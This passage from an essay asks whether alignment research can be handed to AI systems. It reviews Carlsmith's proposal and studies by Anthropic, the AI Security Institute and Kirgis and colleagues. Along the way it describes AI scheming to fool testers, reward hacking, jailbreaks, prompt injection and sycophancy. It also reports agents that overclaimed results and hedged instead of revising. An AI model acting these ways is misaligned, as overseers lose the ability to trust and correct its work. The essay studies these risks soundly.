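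More success on tasks that people can easily check would settle much less, because both sides already expect it. The risk of waiting for better evidence also depends on which side is right. If the experimentalists are right, that evidence should build up gradually as models improve, but if Wentworth is right, some of it may come only from a system that already hides its goals well enough to fool the people testing it.

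## Can research without a paradigm be handed to AI systems?

AI systems can already do some alignment research when people have set the target in advance. Nobody has shown that they can find better concepts and recognise them as better, which is what a field without a paradigm most needs.

Whether alignment has a paradigm matters because AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. Developers usually train a system by rewarding good work, and they decide whether to trust it by checking its work. Both are easiest when people agree on what good work is. If alignment researchers don't agree, developers have to choose whose standards to use, and a system trained to satisfy one school may produce research that the others reject.

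### Three kinds of research

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike for AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier. He also worries that AI systems will soon speed up work on AI capabilities, and that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to keep up.

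Even a capable system that isn't plotting against anyone might fail to produce good research if people can't evaluate what it produces. It could cheat on the test, tell people what they want to hear, or hand them something they have no idea how to judge. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" tasks, there is a score to raise. An example in alignment is reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks.
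- In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but they can run more experiments to check the answers. He puts much of today's experimental alignment research here.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people have to think and argue. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are his main examples outside alignment. Within it, he includes clarifying what agency is and criticising methods that nobody can test yet.

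He expects evaluation to be hardest for conceptual research because people have a poor record of settling such questions. Yudkowsky once gave an example from alignment. Effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano and still couldn't tell who was right, though both were honest human beings. They would have more trouble judging the arguments of an AI system that might be lying.

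Carlsmith isn't sure that conceptual research will be harder to automate in practice. He finds current systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual research doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish. He expects that reaching a safe superintelligence will take a good deal more conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances.

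He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to help with the rest. Thousands of automated researchers could test methods of supervising AI, such as debate, on questions whose answers are known but hidden from the judge. They could also study how models work internally and how training in one area affects behaviour in another. If these experiments showed when people can trust an AI system's judgement, they would have more reason to rely on it for questions they can't check themselves.

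Automation could still make things worse if it speeds up other AI research more than alignment research. One commenter on the essay argued that work on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate, since developers can judge success by results such as revenue and can try again after a failure. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and called it one reason to slow the development of more capable systems.

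### Does normal science need conceptual judgement too?

Another commenter objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds, and thought one team had not measured what it believed it was measuring. The chemicals may leave the gap between two cells well before any cell reabsorbs them. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. The commenter expected some alignment experiments to contain similar mistakes, which only conceptual work would reveal.

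Carlsmith replied that he defined conceptual research by the tools people have for evaluating it, not by the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so it is not conceptual research in his sense. Similarly, if an AI system suggested that the two teams had measured different things, biologists could probably check.

This answers the objection only for ideas that someone has already proposed. The commenter pointed out that if a language model's answer includes a missing idea, a person can usually check it, but nobody can verify an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought other research had much the same difficulty, such as asking an AI system for a better neural network design. They agreed that companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because science needs it. But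 that incentive is weaker for questions that don't affect a product people can test, and alignment has many such questions.

### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Anthropic has tried automating research where success is easy to measure. Its first study, in spring 2026, was about getting a strong model to learn from a weaker supervisor, and it used the measure Leike cites, performance gap recovered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, and that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results did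 not hold in production.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the study in his newsletter Import AI (2026) and thought the real question was when machines could effectively propose their own research directions.

A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

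- flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's rules
- following instructions hidden in the data it is working on
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding its uncertainty

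For each behaviour, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, sharing their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents had up to 48 hours. They tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The score for each benchmark was

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training and 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get (0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. This kept the agents from concentrating on the easiest test.

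On all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on larger models too, and mostly still worked in conversations with an AI auditor. But they may have made the model worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

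For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which benefited from luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with normally distributed random error, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour, it would be about 1 standard deviation too high. This can't explain the improvement on the unseen benchmarks, but it makes the agents' lead over people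 look bigger than it is.

The study partly answers Clark's question. In another 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea and did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. But both groups first read the same human research and stayed close to it. On flattery, for example, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed one published approach. Two agents had to propose more novel methods. A language model judged that they did, but the results were mixed.

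People also decided what the agents should aim for. They chose the ten behaviours, picked the benchmarks after inspecting examples by hand, and selected models with room to improve. These choices contributed to the success. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their results did not generalise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

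Someone can accept all these results without thinking they bring researchers closer to aligning a superintelligence. Wentworth could agree that a method halved a model's deception score and still think the score was the wrong measure. Automation therefore needs much less agreement than a paradigm does, because the people running the system have to choose a score but the field doesn't have to agree that it matters.

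### How honest research could give a false assurance

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the AI Security Institute, discusses what happens when there is no such score. It calls a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong.

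The paper describes a scenario in which each generation of AI helps to assess the safety of the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps to assess its own successor. At first, people set the direction and combine the evidence. Later, the AI agents would do more of this and create their own ways of measuring alignment.

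Even if none of these agents is scheming, their research could still mislead people, because training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers. The mistakes that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. If an agent invents a flawed measure, the flaw could also spread to every later study that relies on it.

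The overall assessment can be wrong even if each study is sound. Suppose ten studies each halve the odds that the next system is scheming. If the odds were even to begin with and the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, this assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the studies are worthless if it is. The probability is then

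0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about fifty times higher. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training. They can produce far more papers as well, which makes the connections harder to see.

Like MIRI, the institute's researchers think people can't rely on later work to correct such errors, because the errors might go unnoticed until developers have deployed a dangerous system.

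Carlsmith's proposal also faces this difficulty. Developers could train a system on questions that people can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to questions they can't. But to find out whether it has, they would need to evaluate its answers to the questions they can't check. The institute's paper suggests practising on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or on research problems solved after the model's training data ends. Such tests could show which methods of supervision help, but they would be less informative about disputes in which the experts themselves disagree.

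The argument is mostly a warning about future systems. The paper acknowledges that errors by today's systems are often easy to catch, and it doesn't estimate how likely a false assessment is.

### Open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

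One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them, which is close to the work on emergent misalignment. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data going into a model that analyses tables. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

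The agents gave up on their best ideas too easily. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changes in the data, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could succeed. One of the original researchers called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, often for good reasons, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both used less than half of their budget.

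Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They caution that they studied only two questions, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They also note that some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models.

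The contrast with Anthropic's August study is still informative because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. In one study, the agents could easily make about 150 attempts and see immediately which were better, while in the other they had to decide whether a failed experiment meant a bad idea or too weak a test. The studies also differed in other ways, such as how the agents worked together, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

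### What about finding a paradigm?

These studies don't test whether AI can find new concepts for a field that lacks them. The questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues came from a discipline where researchers already know roughly what a good paper looks like. Agents that struggle to rethink an experiment seem unlikely to rethink a field, but that is an inference about a few models in 2026.

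Most of this work isn't based on Kuhn. Carlsmith uses "normal science" to mean research that people can check against experiments, whereas Kuhn's normal science requires agreement on problems and on what counts as a solution. Early students of electricity experimented for decades without that agreement. In its paper, the AI Security Institute expects later agents to "generate new research paradigms and metrics", but its example of a paradigm is training strong models with weak supervisors, which is closer to what alignment researchers call an agenda. Chen and colleagues distinguish measurable failures from research that is hard to supervise, and Kirgis and colleagues distinguish verifiable tasks from open-ended ones. Both distinctions resemble Kuhn's contrast between puzzles and other problems, though neither group uses his vocabulary.

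One essay on the alignment forums makes the link to Kuhn directly. It suggests testing whether alignment has become paradigmatic by training AI systems as researchers on the field's existing work. If they do badly, either the models aren't capable enough or the work is poor material to learn from. But someone has to judge how well they do. A system trained on MIRI's papers might impress only MIRI, which would show that it had learned one school's standards.

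An AI system might still help produce a paradigm without being trained to. Franklin's rivals didn't need a score to see that he had explained the Leyden jar, and alignment researchers might recognise a comparable result whether a person or a machine had found it. Generating thousands of ideas would make such a result more likely, but people would have to pick it out, and the schools would have to agree that it solved something important.
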